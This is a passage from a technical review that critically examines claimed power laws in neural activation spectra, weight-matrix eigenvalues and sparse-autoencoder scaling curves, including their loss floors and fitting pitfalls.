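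Much of the interest in activation spectra comes from an experiment on mice. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex while mice looked at 2,800 natural images. They found that the variance along the n-th principal axis of the responses fell as 1/n, a rank exponent of 1. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the pattern in the responses persisted after the researchers removed that spectrum from the images.

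Stringer and colleagues explained an exponent near 1 as a trade-off between efficiency and smoothness. A flat spectrum lets the neurons carry the most information, because each one responds to something different. But if the spectrum is too flat, tiny changes in an image cause large changes in the response. They proved that, for images that vary in d dimensions, a smooth response requires the eigenvalues to fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). The limiting exponent, 1 + 2/d, is 1.5 for d = 4 and close to 1 for natural images, which have a very large d. An exponent of 1 would mean that the visual cortex uses a code about as efficient as a smooth code can be.

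Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, and this noise has its own spectrum. Stringer and colleagues removed the noise by showing every image twice and using cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA). This method finds the principal axes of the first set of responses and projects both sets onto them. For each axis, it then averages the product of the two projections across images. The noise differs between the two showings, so it averages out and leaves the variance due to the images.

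*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) found a bias in this procedure. The axes come from noisy responses, so they may not be the axes along which the images cause the most variation. In simulations that matched the seven original recordings but had an exact power law built in, fitting a line to the cvPCA estimates consistently gave too small an exponent.

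Their own method computes unbiased estimates of the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and so on for higher powers, without estimating the axes. It then looks for a spectrum with the same averages. In the simulations it recovered the true exponent. On the real data, no single power law matched the estimated averages to within their error. A broken power law did in all seven recordings, with a rank exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest. Stringer and colleagues had fitted eigenvalues 11 to 500, which leaves out the shallow part. But even for the tail, cvPCA gave an exponent of 1.01 on average, compared with 1.20 for the new method.

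The broken curve also shows how much the fitted range matters. A line from its first eigenvalue to its thousandth has a slope of −0.97, although no part of the curve has that slope.

There is strong evidence against a single power law but weaker evidence for exactly two. Pospisil and Pillow compared the broken power law with a single one, and a smoothly bending spectrum might fit just as well. The estimated slope of the tail also depends on the assumed shape. Under their fitted curve with 10,000 neurons, the ten largest eigenvalues make up about 30% of the sum of the eigenvalues, but 81% of the sum of their squares and 95% of the sum of their cubes. The averages of higher powers therefore provide little information about the tail, and the exponent of 1.2 comes mainly from the averages of the first two powers.

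After the correction, about 357 dimensions are enough to capture 75% of the variance in the cortex, whereas a power law with an exponent of 1 would require 902. The corrected exponent of 1.2 is still consistent with the theory of smooth responses because it is above the limit of 1, but it is no longer right at that limit.

The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, a theory paper that assumes the 1/n law, repeats its calculation with the two new slopes and finds the same qualitative behaviour. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) still uses an exponent near 1 as the reference for the mouse. It reports that among neural networks trained to predict the responses of mouse neurons, the better predictors have smaller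 exponents (a correlation of −0.81), closer to that reference.

Results from other species have not settled the question. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) also found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but it used cvPCA and had only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports scale-free spectra in brain scans of people viewing thousands of images, and concludes that the dimensionality of the visual cortex is unbounded. A finite set of images cannot establish that the dimensionality is unbounded, for the same reason that a finite network cannot establish regular variation.

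### Sixteen brain regions and two rivals

Morales and colleagues went further than most by comparing the power law with other distributions. They used recordings from 16 brain regions in resting mice, with an average of 160 to 420 neurons per region. They grouped the most strongly correlated neurons into clusters, fitted a power law to the eigenvalues within the clusters, and ran likelihood-ratio tests against an exponential and a lognormal.

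The exponential fitted significantly worse in 14 of the 16 regions. The lognormal fitted about equally well in all 16, so the data could not exclude it. This is unsurprising, because each matrix has at most a few hundred eigenvalues, and even the most powerful test against a lognormal can need more than that.

For the rank plots, Morales and colleagues compared R² for a power law with R² for an exponential. An exponential is a weak alternative because it falls by the same factor at every step in rank. If it falls by a factor of 3 between ranks 1 and 10, it must fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, between ranks 10 and 100, whereas a power law would fall by another factor of 3. Nearly any broad spectrum lies closer to the power law, so fitting better than an exponential shows only that the spectrum is broad. A study that compares only these two does not rule out a lognormal or a stretched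 exponential.

As a control in the same work, Morales and colleagues shuffled each neuron's activity in time, which destroys the correlations between neurons. The spectrum still declined and looked roughly like a power law with a smaller exponent, which they attribute to differences in how often the neurons fire. On closer inspection, a power law no longer fit the shuffled data well, but a reader who saw only a log-log plot might not have noticed.

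### Activations in artificial networks

Machine-learning researchers took up the 1/n law quickly. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested whether it makes a network harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. They saw no prior reason to expect a power law in an artificial network, so they imposed one while training on handwritten digits. They penalized each eigenvalue, from the tenth onward, for departing from a 1/n target, and added an extra penalty if the spectrum fell too slowly.

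A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons became much more robust to two standard attacks, although its training included no adversarial images. In deeper networks, the middle layers also affected robustness. When Nassar and colleagues forced the second of three hidden layers to have a flat spectrum, a fully connected network became fragile, and imposing the 1/n law on the last layer did not restore its robustness.

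This is experimental evidence that changing a spectrum can change a network's behaviour. But all the experiments used a target exponent of 1, so they don't show that 1 works better than 0.8 or 1.2, or that a power law works better than another curve with a similar spread. The penalty also made the spectrum much less concentrated in a few directions, which alone might explain the benefit.

In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) fitted a rank exponent to the activation spectra of many layers in three families of networks pretrained on photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations for a new set of images. They do not state the fitting range in the main text. The exponents were below 1 in most middle layers of convolutional networks, above 1 in most layers of vision transformers, and near 1 in the deepest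 layers of all the networks.

The classifier was most accurate where the exponent was near 1. Among layers with exponents above 1, accuracy on the new images had a correlation of −0.922 with the exponent. For exponents below 1, a figure caption gives a correlation of 0.493. The text repeats −0.922, which must be a mistake because accuracy would then fall as the exponent rose towards 1. On a second task, recognising indoor scenes, the correlations were −0.667 for exponents above 1 and 0.708 for those below, but the ResNets, one of the three families, did not follow the pattern.

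Deeper layers are better at recognising objects, because the networks were trained to do that, and they also have exponents closer to 1. But any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate with accuracy. A more convincing test would compare the same layer across many networks of the same design.

### What a random layer inherits

An activation spectrum can also follow a power law because the input's spectrum does. An untrained linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W of random weights. If x has covariance Σ, the output has covariance WΣWᵀ, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of Σ^(1/2)·WᵀW·Σ^(1/2). When the layer has many more outputs than inputs, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the output's spectrum is nearly a constant multiple of the input's and has the same exponent.

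Nonlinear layers can preserve the exponent too. Suppose a layer's inputs are independent, the i-th input has variance i^(−γ), and the layer also computes products of pairs of inputs. The product of inputs i and j has variance (ij)^(−γ), and about M·ln M pairs have ij ≤ M. The sorted variances of these products therefore again fall with exponent γ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

An exponent measured in a trained network may thus be a property of its training images or text. Stringer and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the power law from their images and showing the altered images. For an artificial network, an easier control is to measure the spectrum of the input and of the same network before training. Only a difference from both baselines can reflect what the network has learned.

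### The shape of a learned dictionary

The columns of an SAE's decoder also form a cloud of points, one for each latent. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) described these clouds for Google's Gemma-2-2b as "fractal cucumbers", whose widths fall as a power law from one dimension to the next. They fitted a straight line to the 100 largest eigenvalues on log-log axes and found slopes of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. They suggest that the steeper slope at layer 12 may mean that the middle layers compress information into fewer directions. The power law was much less pronounced in the model's activations than in the decoder columns.

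Li and colleagues compared the spectra with that of an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which is equally wide in every direction. For 16,384 points in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the 100 largest eigenvalues of such a cloud would have a slope of only about −0.03. The comparison shows that the dictionaries are not isotropic, but any cloud longer in some directions than in others would also differ from this baseline. They tested no alternative to the power law.

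The fits also cover a narrow range of eigenvalues. The ranks run from 1 to 100, but at a slope of −0.24 the largest eigenvalue is only three times the hundredth, and at −0.47 it is less than nine times the hundredth. Many curves are nearly straight over so small a range. For example, if all 2,304 eigenvalues followed a lognormal with σ = 1.26, a line fitted to the 100 largest would also have a slope of −0.47, with an R² of 0.994.

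The differences between layers could still be real, since the same fit gave a slope twice as steep in the middle of the model as at either end. But they would be differences in how concentrated the dictionaries are, and those can exist without a power law. To distinguish a power law from a lognormal, researchers would need to fit many more of the eigenvalues and correct for the limited number of latents, because a lognormal's bend becomes obvious only among the smaller eigenvalues.

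### Heavy tails in weight matrices

The most ambitious claim about spectra concerns weights. Before training, the entries of a weight matrix W are independent random numbers, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. Training pushes some eigenvalues beyond that edge. In *Implicit self-regularization in deep neural networks* (2021), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that in small or older networks, a few large eigenvalues separate from a random bulk, while in large modern ones, the spectrum has a power-law tail with no clear boundary between signal and noise.

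Such tails resemble those of random matrices whose entries follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney attribute them to correlations that training builds up among the weights, and don't claim that the individual weights follow a power law. They call the result heavy-tailed self-regularization because they think it restrains the network much as an explicit penalty on complexity would. On this account, a smaller density exponent means stronger correlations. They estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, with x_min from the KS rule and the largest eigenvalue as the upper limit. Later work by Martin and others used such exponents, along with the sizes of the matrices, to predict without test data which trained networks perform best.

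Thamm and colleagues tested whether the eigenvalues of eight weight matrices from image classifiers follow a power law. They ran the bootstrap test with 2,500 artificial datasets and a threshold of 0.05, then checked whether adding an exponential cutoff improved the fit. The table gives their results and the number of eigenvalues in each matrix.

| Network and layer | Eigenvalues | Density exponent | Goodness-of-fit p | p for adding a cutoff | Pure power law |
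|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1024, second layer | 512 | 2.51 | 0.0019 | 0.000 | Rejected |
| miniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 300 | 2.14 | 0.9628 | 0.363 | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | 0.359 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | 0.211 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.9990 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
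| VGG19, first dense layer | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.0011 | 0.142 | Rejected |
| VGG19, second dense layer | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | 0.055 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third dense layer | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.0590 | 0.001 | Rejected for cutoff |

The test does not reject the pure power law in two of the eight matrices. Both are among the smaller ones, with 300 and 1,000 eigenvalues, and the test rejects the power law in all four matrices with 4,096. The two smaller matrices may therefore have passed only because they provided too little data to reject it. Thamm and colleagues write that they accept the power law in "a single case", but they are referring only to the dense layers of AlexNet and VGG19, the two large pretrained networks.

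The rejections are convincing because the test allows for more scatter than eigenvalues normally have. A p-value of 0.0004 means that only one of the 2,500 artificial datasets was as far from its fitted curve as the real spectrum was. But the table compares the pure power law only with a power law with a cutoff, not with a lognormal or stretched exponential, and the cutoff did not significantly improve the fit for four of the rejected matrices. The results therefore show that a pure power law is wrong for most of these layers, but they don't show which curve is right.

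Thamm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by computing the local slope of the exceedance plot, which should be constant if the tail follows a power law. In the third dense layer of VGG19, the exceedance exponent was about 1 for moderately large eigenvalues and about 2 for the largest, so the density exponent rose from about 2 to about 3. They accept that the spectra are heavy-tailed but regard a fitted exponent as a "heuristic tool" for comparing them.

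These tests cover a few image classifiers, the largest from 2012 and 2014. They refute the idea that trained weight matrices generally have exact power-law tails, but they don't show how common such tails are in language models.

### Can the exponent predict quality anyway?

A fitted exponent can be useful even if the eigenvalues don't follow a power law. The maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the average of ln(λ/x_min) over the eigenvalues λ above the cutoff x_min, so it measures how far they extend beyond the cutoff, whatever their distribution. If training lengthens the tail in a way that improves the network, the exponent can correlate with accuracy, just as average income can predict health whatever the distribution of incomes.

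A rejected power law cannot explain the correlation, so the correlation needs evidence of its own. The exponent should predict better than simpler measures of the same spectrum, such as the largest eigenvalue or the share of variance in the top ten eigenvalues, including on networks that were not used to choose the method. Comparisons between layers need particular care when the KS rule is used to choose a separate cutoff for each layer. In the eight matrices that Thamm and colleagues tested, x_min ranged from 0.275 to 3.389, so the exponents describe different parts of the spectra.

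One of their experiments also suggests that a heavier tail does not always mean higher accuracy. They trained three networks of the same design on small photographs but varied how far the weights moved from their starting values. The network whose weights barely moved kept almost the original random spectrum in the layer they examined and classified 50.4% of new images correctly. The one whose weights moved furthest had the heaviest tail, with the most large singular values, and reached 52.7%. The one in between was the most accurate, at 55.2%, though three networks are too few to establish a rule.

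A single exponent can also hide important differences. Pospisil and Pillow compared the spectrum of the mouse data with a power law with an exponent of 1, using two common measures of dimensionality. The real spectrum needed fewer dimensions to reach 75% of the variance, but its participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², was 1.68 times as high. The code is therefore lower-dimensional than the 1/n law implies by the first measure and higher-dimensional by the second, because the top ten eigenvalues are unusually equal and the rest fall off quickly. Changing the exponent of a single power law could not reproduce both results.

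## Does dictionary error fall as a power of dictionary size?

A curve of reconstruction error against dictionary size is in one respect easier to test than a spectrum, because each point comes from a separate training run. But there are often only two to seven points. They are not a sample from a distribution, so regression replaces the KS distance and the bootstrap. A good check on the fitted curve is whether it predicts the error at dictionary sizes left out of the fit.

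In this section, n is the number of latents (the width of the SAE) and k is the number active per token. The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce, so an SAE that always outputs the average activation has an error of 1.

### What a loss floor does to the exponent

Suppose the true error is 0.10 + 2·n^(−0.3), with a floor of 0.10 and a width exponent of 0.3. The table compares this error with a straight line fitted on log-log axes to its values at the first four sizes.

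| Latents | True error | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.352 | 0.332 |
| 10,000 | 0.226 | 0.240 |
| 100,000 | 0.163 | 0.173 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| 10,000,000 (not in the fit) | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000,000 (not in the fit) | 0.104 | 0.047 |

The line's exponent is 0.14, less than half the true value. Over the thousandfold range of the fit, the line is never off by more than 6%, and its R² is 0.977. But when extrapolated to 10 million latents it is 23% too low, and at a billion it predicts an error below the floor.

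For a curve c·n^(−b) + e, the local exponent at any size is b times the share of the error above the floor e. In the example, that share falls from 72% at 1,000 latents to 24% at a million, so the local exponent falls from 0.21 to 0.07. Two studies of the same SAEs could therefore report different exponents just because they covered different sizes.

A quick check for a floor is to measure the error at dictionary sizes that double each time. If the error follows c·n^(−b) + e, where e is the floor, each doubling reduces the error by 2^(−b) times as much as the previous doubling did. The floor cancels out of these reductions, so the ratio of successive reductions gives b.

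### The joint law in latents and sparsity

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to all the combinations of n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k).

For a fixed k, this is a power law plus a floor, with width exponent b = 0.017 + 0.042·ln k and floor e = 0.267·k^(−0.085). More active latents make the curve steeper and lower the floor slightly, as these values calculated from the formula show.

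| Active latents k | Width exponent b | Floor e | Error at a million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.211 | 0.408 |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.357 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.278 |

At a million latents, the floor makes up more than half of the error in every row. If the formula held for all sizes, even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active latents would leave a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained.

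The formula applies only when k is small. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions, and in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends bend noticeably at k = 512. The exponent also depends on the language model. At the same k, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach a given error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

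The series trained to convergence does not include the largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and would have been the best test of the floor. The number of training tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, and Gao and colleagues did not have enough computing power to finish that run. The largest SAE's reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When the researchers substituted them for GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

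### Similar curves, different exponents

The fits for SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts include no floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports width exponents from 0.12 to 0.18 for four values of k and two fields of science, with R² above 0.93. But the five widths in its results table span only a factor of four, from 3,072 to 12,288.

Over such a narrow range, the published errors for computer science abstracts with k = 16 can't distinguish an exponent of 0.13 from one twice as large. The error falls from 0.2284 to 0.1897, which gives an exponent of 0.13 without a floor. A curve with a floor of 0.10 and an exponent of 0.26 passes through the same endpoints, and the two curves differ by only 0.4% in the middle of the range. The scatter between runs is larger than that. For astronomy abstracts with k = 128, for instance, the error rises by 1.5%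 between 4,608 and 6,144 latents.

Most of these studies look at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law separately to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs released by Google. At most layers, however, only two SAE widths can be compared (16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smaller model, 16,000 and 128,000 for the larger). A power law can fit any two such points exactly, so these layers provide an exponent but don't test the law.

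Three layers in each model have dictionaries at more widths, up to seven, the largest with about a million latents. For these layers, Zaher and colleagues could also fit a floor. In the smaller model at k = 50, the exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. The almost twofold difference in how fast the layers' error seemed to fall was therefore nearly all a difference in their floors.

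Whether a fit includes a floor also affects comparisons between studies. Zaher and colleagues note that their exponent without a floor, at a depth of five-sixths, is within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 law's 0.181 for k = 50, which comes from a fit with a floor. A power law without a floor, fitted to the GPT-4 law over the same widths, has an exponent of only about 0.10, so part of the agreement is a coincidence.

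Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, added the amount of training data. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B with k = 32, combining four widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, three training lengths from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens, and eight amounts of repetition. Written for the unexplained share of the variance, their law is

error = 0.240 + 0.328·n^(−0.486) + 0.440·T^(−0.477).

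The coefficients reproduce the measured values if n is in thousands of latents and T is in millions of tokens. T is the effective number of tokens, which discounts repeats. If training uses U different tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, T = U·(1 + R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))). The constant R*, which controls how soon repetition stops helping, works out to about 24 passes for the narrowest SAEs and 8 for the widest.

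The width exponent of 0.486 is nearly three times the 0.163 that Gao and colleagues found for k = 32. But the best measured errors at the longest training length are 0.347, 0.319, 0.297 and 0.280, and a straight line fitted to these on log-log axes gives an exponent of only 0.10. The three doublings of dictionary size reduce the error by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, so each reduction is about 0.77 times the previous one. By the doubling rule, this implies b ≈ 0.37 and an error floor of about 0.22. The same set of SAEs can therefore give an exponent of 0.10, 0.37 or 0.49, depending on which curve is fitted and which runs are included.

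| SAEs | Widths | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, k = 50 | – | 0.10 (calculated, 16,000 to 128,000 latents) | 0.18 |
| Text embeddings, k = 16 to 128 | 5 | 0.12 to 0.18 | – |
| Zaher and colleagues, three layers of Gemma 2 2B, k = 50 | up to 7 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| Koriagin and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B, k = 32 | 4 | 0.10 (calculated) | 0.49 |

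The exponents from fits without a floor are fairly similar, because they mostly describe how much the error falls over the sizes tested. The exponents from fits with a floor differ more, because the exponent b and the floor e can compensate for each other. A higher floor leaves less error for the power law to fit, and that remainder falls more steeply.

### How well have the floors been tested?

Koriagin and colleagues tested their law on held-out data. They first fitted it to the shortest and longest training lengths, and it predicted results at the middle length with a typical error of 0.003. They then fitted it to the three smaller widths, and it predicted results at the largest width well at 1.28 billion tokens but less well with shorter training. The second test is more relevant to the width exponent, although it extrapolates by only a factor of two.

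The law also has a structural problem, because its last term is the same for every width if all the tokens are fresh. Doubling the training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens should therefore reduce every SAE's error by about 0.006. The best measured error fell by less than 0.001 for the two smallest widths and by 0.009 for the largest, so the widest SAEs were still improving when training stopped. Incomplete training raises the error at the largest widths, which flattens the curve just as a floor would. Longer training would probably lower both the fitted floor and the exponent.

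The same concern applies to the Gemma SAEs, the widest of which were the furthest from convergence. Zaher and colleagues also removed 19 of 212 interpolated values, mostly at the two largest widths, before fitting the floors. For example, they removed values where the error rose with width, because no curve of the proposed kind can rise. This may be a reasonable way to remove badly trained SAEs, but it discards the evidence that would count against the whole family of curves.

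They compared the floor curve with three alternatives: the sum of two power laws, a power law with a gradual bend, and a different dependence on k. The floor curve had the best Akaike score at five of the six layers. Most SAE studies have tried fewer alternatives, but none of these three bends steadily in ln n, as a quadratic would. The sum of two power laws is also very hard to distinguish from the floor curve if the second exponent is small.

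### What might the floor be?

A floor makes sense for a language model, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but it is surprising for an SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could have one in every direction and reconstruct any activation with a single active latent. The true limit of the error is therefore zero, even for k = 1.

But the approach to that limit can be extremely slow. If the activations pointed equally in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, the error with k = 1 would fall as roughly n^(−2/767), or by about 2% for a thousandfold increase in latents. In a similar experiment with k = 32, Gao and colleagues found an exponent of 0.04 on 768-dimensional random noise, compared with 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations. They suggest that activations mix components with more and less structure, and that the least structured part contributes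 what looks like a constant error. With an exponent of 0.04, that error would fall by only 15% between 16,000 and a million latents.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran text through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, recorded what the SAEs failed to reconstruct for each token, and used linear regression to predict this error vector from the original activation. The regression accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear map can recover what is missing along directions an SAE has not yet learned. Engels and colleagues call the error that the regression did not predict "nonlinear".

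In the middle layers, widening the SAEs at a fixed number of active latents reduced only the linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and their latents were less interpretable. A slower but better method of choosing the active latents barely reduced the nonlinear error, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause.

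Nonlinear error therefore probably explains much of the floor, but it does not explain all of it. The floor that Engels and colleagues fitted is higher than the nonlinear error, so some linearly predictable error would remain at any width. This remaining error could come from dense structure that a sparse dictionary cannot capture, or the fitted floor could be too high because the widest SAEs had too little training.

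Zaher and colleagues propose curvature as a further cause. If activations lie on a curved surface, a combination of a few fixed directions fits the surface well only near one point. They tested this by training SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each of 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For surfaces of at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variance in the width exponent, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variance in error at the largest width, and dimension for 23%.

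This is good evidence that curvature raises the error at practical widths. An appendix of the paper also argues that at small k the curvature error would survive even with infinitely many latents. That can't be right if the latents may point in every direction, because each activation would then have a latent that matches it. The paper's conclusion makes the weaker claim that extra latents reduce this error only slowly, and leaves open whether it would vanish with infinitely many.

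### Does the exponent come from firing frequencies?

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* derives the width exponent from how often features occur. Rank the features by frequency and suppose that the i-th one occurs on a share of tokens proportional to i^(−γ), where γ is the rank exponent. In the simplest case, each feature needs exactly one latent. The best SAE with n latents then covers the n most common features, and its error is the total frequency of the rest:

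Σ i^(−γ) over i > n ≈ n^(−(γ − 1))/(γ − 1).

The width exponent is therefore γ − 1. The straight-line and shifted Zipf fits to language-model SAEs described earlier gave γ between 1.0 and 1.2, which would put the width exponent between 0 and 0.2. The exponents from the text embeddings and the GPT-4 value of 0.163 for k = 32 lie in this range, but an exponent of 0.49 would require γ = 1.49. Whether the theory agrees with the data thus depends on how an analyst handles the floor, which the theory does not include.

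The result also depends on the frequencies following a power law. If 32,768 features had lognormal frequencies with σ = 2, the error would fall with an average exponent of 0.24 between 100 and 1,000 latents and 0.82 between 1,000 and 10,000. On log-log axes that curve bends downwards, whereas a floor would bend it upwards.

Some features may need more than one latent. A feature that varies around a circle, for example, lets an SAE keep reducing its loss by placing more and more latents along the circle. Suppose that m latents reduce the error on any one feature to m^(−δ). The SAE has to divide its n latents among the features so as to minimise the sum of i^(−γ)·m_i^(−δ), where m_i is the number of latents for feature i. At the best division, one more latent would help every feature equally, so i^(−γ)·m_i^(−(δ + 1)) is the same for all of them. This gives

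m_i ∝ i^(−γ/(1 + δ)).

What happens as the dictionary grows depends on whether γ/(1 + δ) is above or below 1.

If δ is greater than γ − 1, the exponent γ/(1 + δ) is below 1 and the allocation declines slowly with rank. New latents then go mainly to new features, the number of features found grows in proportion to n, and the error still falls as n^(−(γ − 1)).

If δ is less than γ − 1, the sum of i^(−γ/(1 + δ)) over all ranks i is finite, so each common feature keeps a fixed share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. The allocation falls to one latent at the rank where n·i^(−γ/(1 + δ)) ≈ 1. The number of features found therefore grows only as n^((1 + δ)/γ), and the error falls as n^(−δ). In a simulation with γ = 1.5 where only the most common feature could absorb extra latents, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

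It is unknown which case applies to real SAEs. The paper measured δ ≈ 0.05 for ReLU SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which puts the boundary at γ = 1.05. Peter and Søgaard's three fits, all for the same layer of one model, fall on both sides of that boundary.

The paper's own measurements fall outside the range its theory covers. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2, the firing frequencies between ranks 100 and 10,000 fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, so γ was 0.74 and 0.57. The paper converts these to a width exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7, but its formula, γ − 1, gives those values only for slopes of −1.5 to −1.7. With γ below 1, the formula gives a negative exponent, and the total frequency of an infinite list of features would be infinite. The power law would therefore have to stop at some rank, and the error would depend on where it stops.

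Even if γ is as high as 1.2, the consequences are milder than in the simulation. With δ = 0.05, the number of features found would grow as n^0.875, so increasing the number of latents 1,000-fold would increase the number of features found about 420-fold. If δ were close to zero, the increase would be about 320-fold.

There is also evidence that real features may not absorb many latents. The hollow spheres contain only points at a fixed distance from the centre, whereas real features vary in how strongly they activate. When the paper's experiments used varying distances, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Beyond that, additional latents are better used for new features.

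### A test with criteria fixed in advance

SAE researchers could use a stricter test from a study of small language models. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained models on transcripts of speech recorded around young children and on artificial dialogues. They measured prediction error at eight amounts of training text, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random selections of text for each. They then fitted a power law with a floor, using five criteria for an adequate fit that they had set before looking at the results.

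| Criterion | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Stable parameters | Exponent between 0.05 and 1.5, with an uncertainty of at most half its value; the same result from different starting points |
| Better than alternatives | Corrected Akaike score at least 2 lower than a log-linear curve's, and at most 2 higher than a log-quadratic curve's |
| Close fit | Weighted R² of at least 0.98; no residual above 2.5 standard deviations; no more than four residuals in a row with the same sign |
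| Prediction | At least seven of the eight sizes predicted within two standard deviations when left out of the fit; average error at most 1.1 times the log-quadratic curve's |
| Repeatability | Consistent estimates from all three selections of text |

None of the main fits met all five. For the smaller model trained on the children's recordings, the power law had an R² of 0.965, which many papers would present as strong support. But its Akaike score was worse than the log-linear curve's (71.9 compared with 58.5), and in representative tests it predicted the error to within two standard deviations for at most two of the eight left-out sizes.

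Feng and Frank do not conclude that power laws fail for language models in general. They used the same training settings at every size, and separate tests showed that other settings would have worked better. A curve can fail a power-law test because the models were badly trained at some sizes, and wide SAEs may be badly trained in the same way.

Most of the SAE studies would fail a power-law test for lack of data, whatever their exponents. Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE in their main grid only once, so they can't tell whether the bend in the curve comes from differences between runs. The usual corrected Akaike score for a curve with a floor requires at least six dictionary sizes, because it counts four fitted quantities (c, b, e and the amount of scatter) and divides by the number of sizes minus five. The text-embedding SAEs have five sizes and the Llama SAEs four. Among the Gemma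 SAEs, only the few layers with six or seven sizes have enough.

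## What would follow from a confirmed power law?

If better data confirmed one of these power laws against every rival, people would want to use it to explain where the pattern comes from or to predict what lies outside the measured range. The fitted curve does little to explain the pattern's origin, and predicting from it is risky unless it also holds beyond the data.

### How preferential attachment works

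Mitzenmacher (2001), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, shows that preferential attachment can also produce exponents other than the 3 of Barabási and Albert's model. In this version, web pages arrive one at a time, each with one outgoing link. With probability q the link goes to a random page, and otherwise it goes to a page chosen in proportion to the links that page already has. The number of pages with j incoming links rises when a page with j − 1 links gains one, and falls when a page with j links gains one. Once the shares c_j of pages with j links have settled, these gains and losses give

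c_j·(1 + q + j(1 − q)) = c_(j−1)·(q + (j − 1)(1 − q)).

For large j, each share is smaller than the one before by a fraction of about (2 − q)/((1 − q)·j). A power law j^(−α) shrinks by a fraction of about α/j, so

α = (2 − q)/(1 − q).

If a tenth of the links are random, α is about 2.1. If half are random, it is 3.

Yule proposed a similar process in 1925 to explain why a few plant genera have so many species. In Newman's account, one new genus appears for every m species that join existing genera, which gives α = 2 + 1/m. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so m is about 2 and α should be about 2.5, and the measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. But Newman thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the model ignores extinction. More general versions of the process have an adjustable constant, so they can match any exponent above 2.

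### How a lognormal turns into a power law

In multiplicative growth, a quantity X changes by a random factor F at each step, so X_t = F_t·X_(t−1). Taking logarithms gives

ln X_t = ln X_0 + ln F_1 + … + ln F_t.

A sum of many independent terms with finite variance is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so X_t is approximately lognormal.

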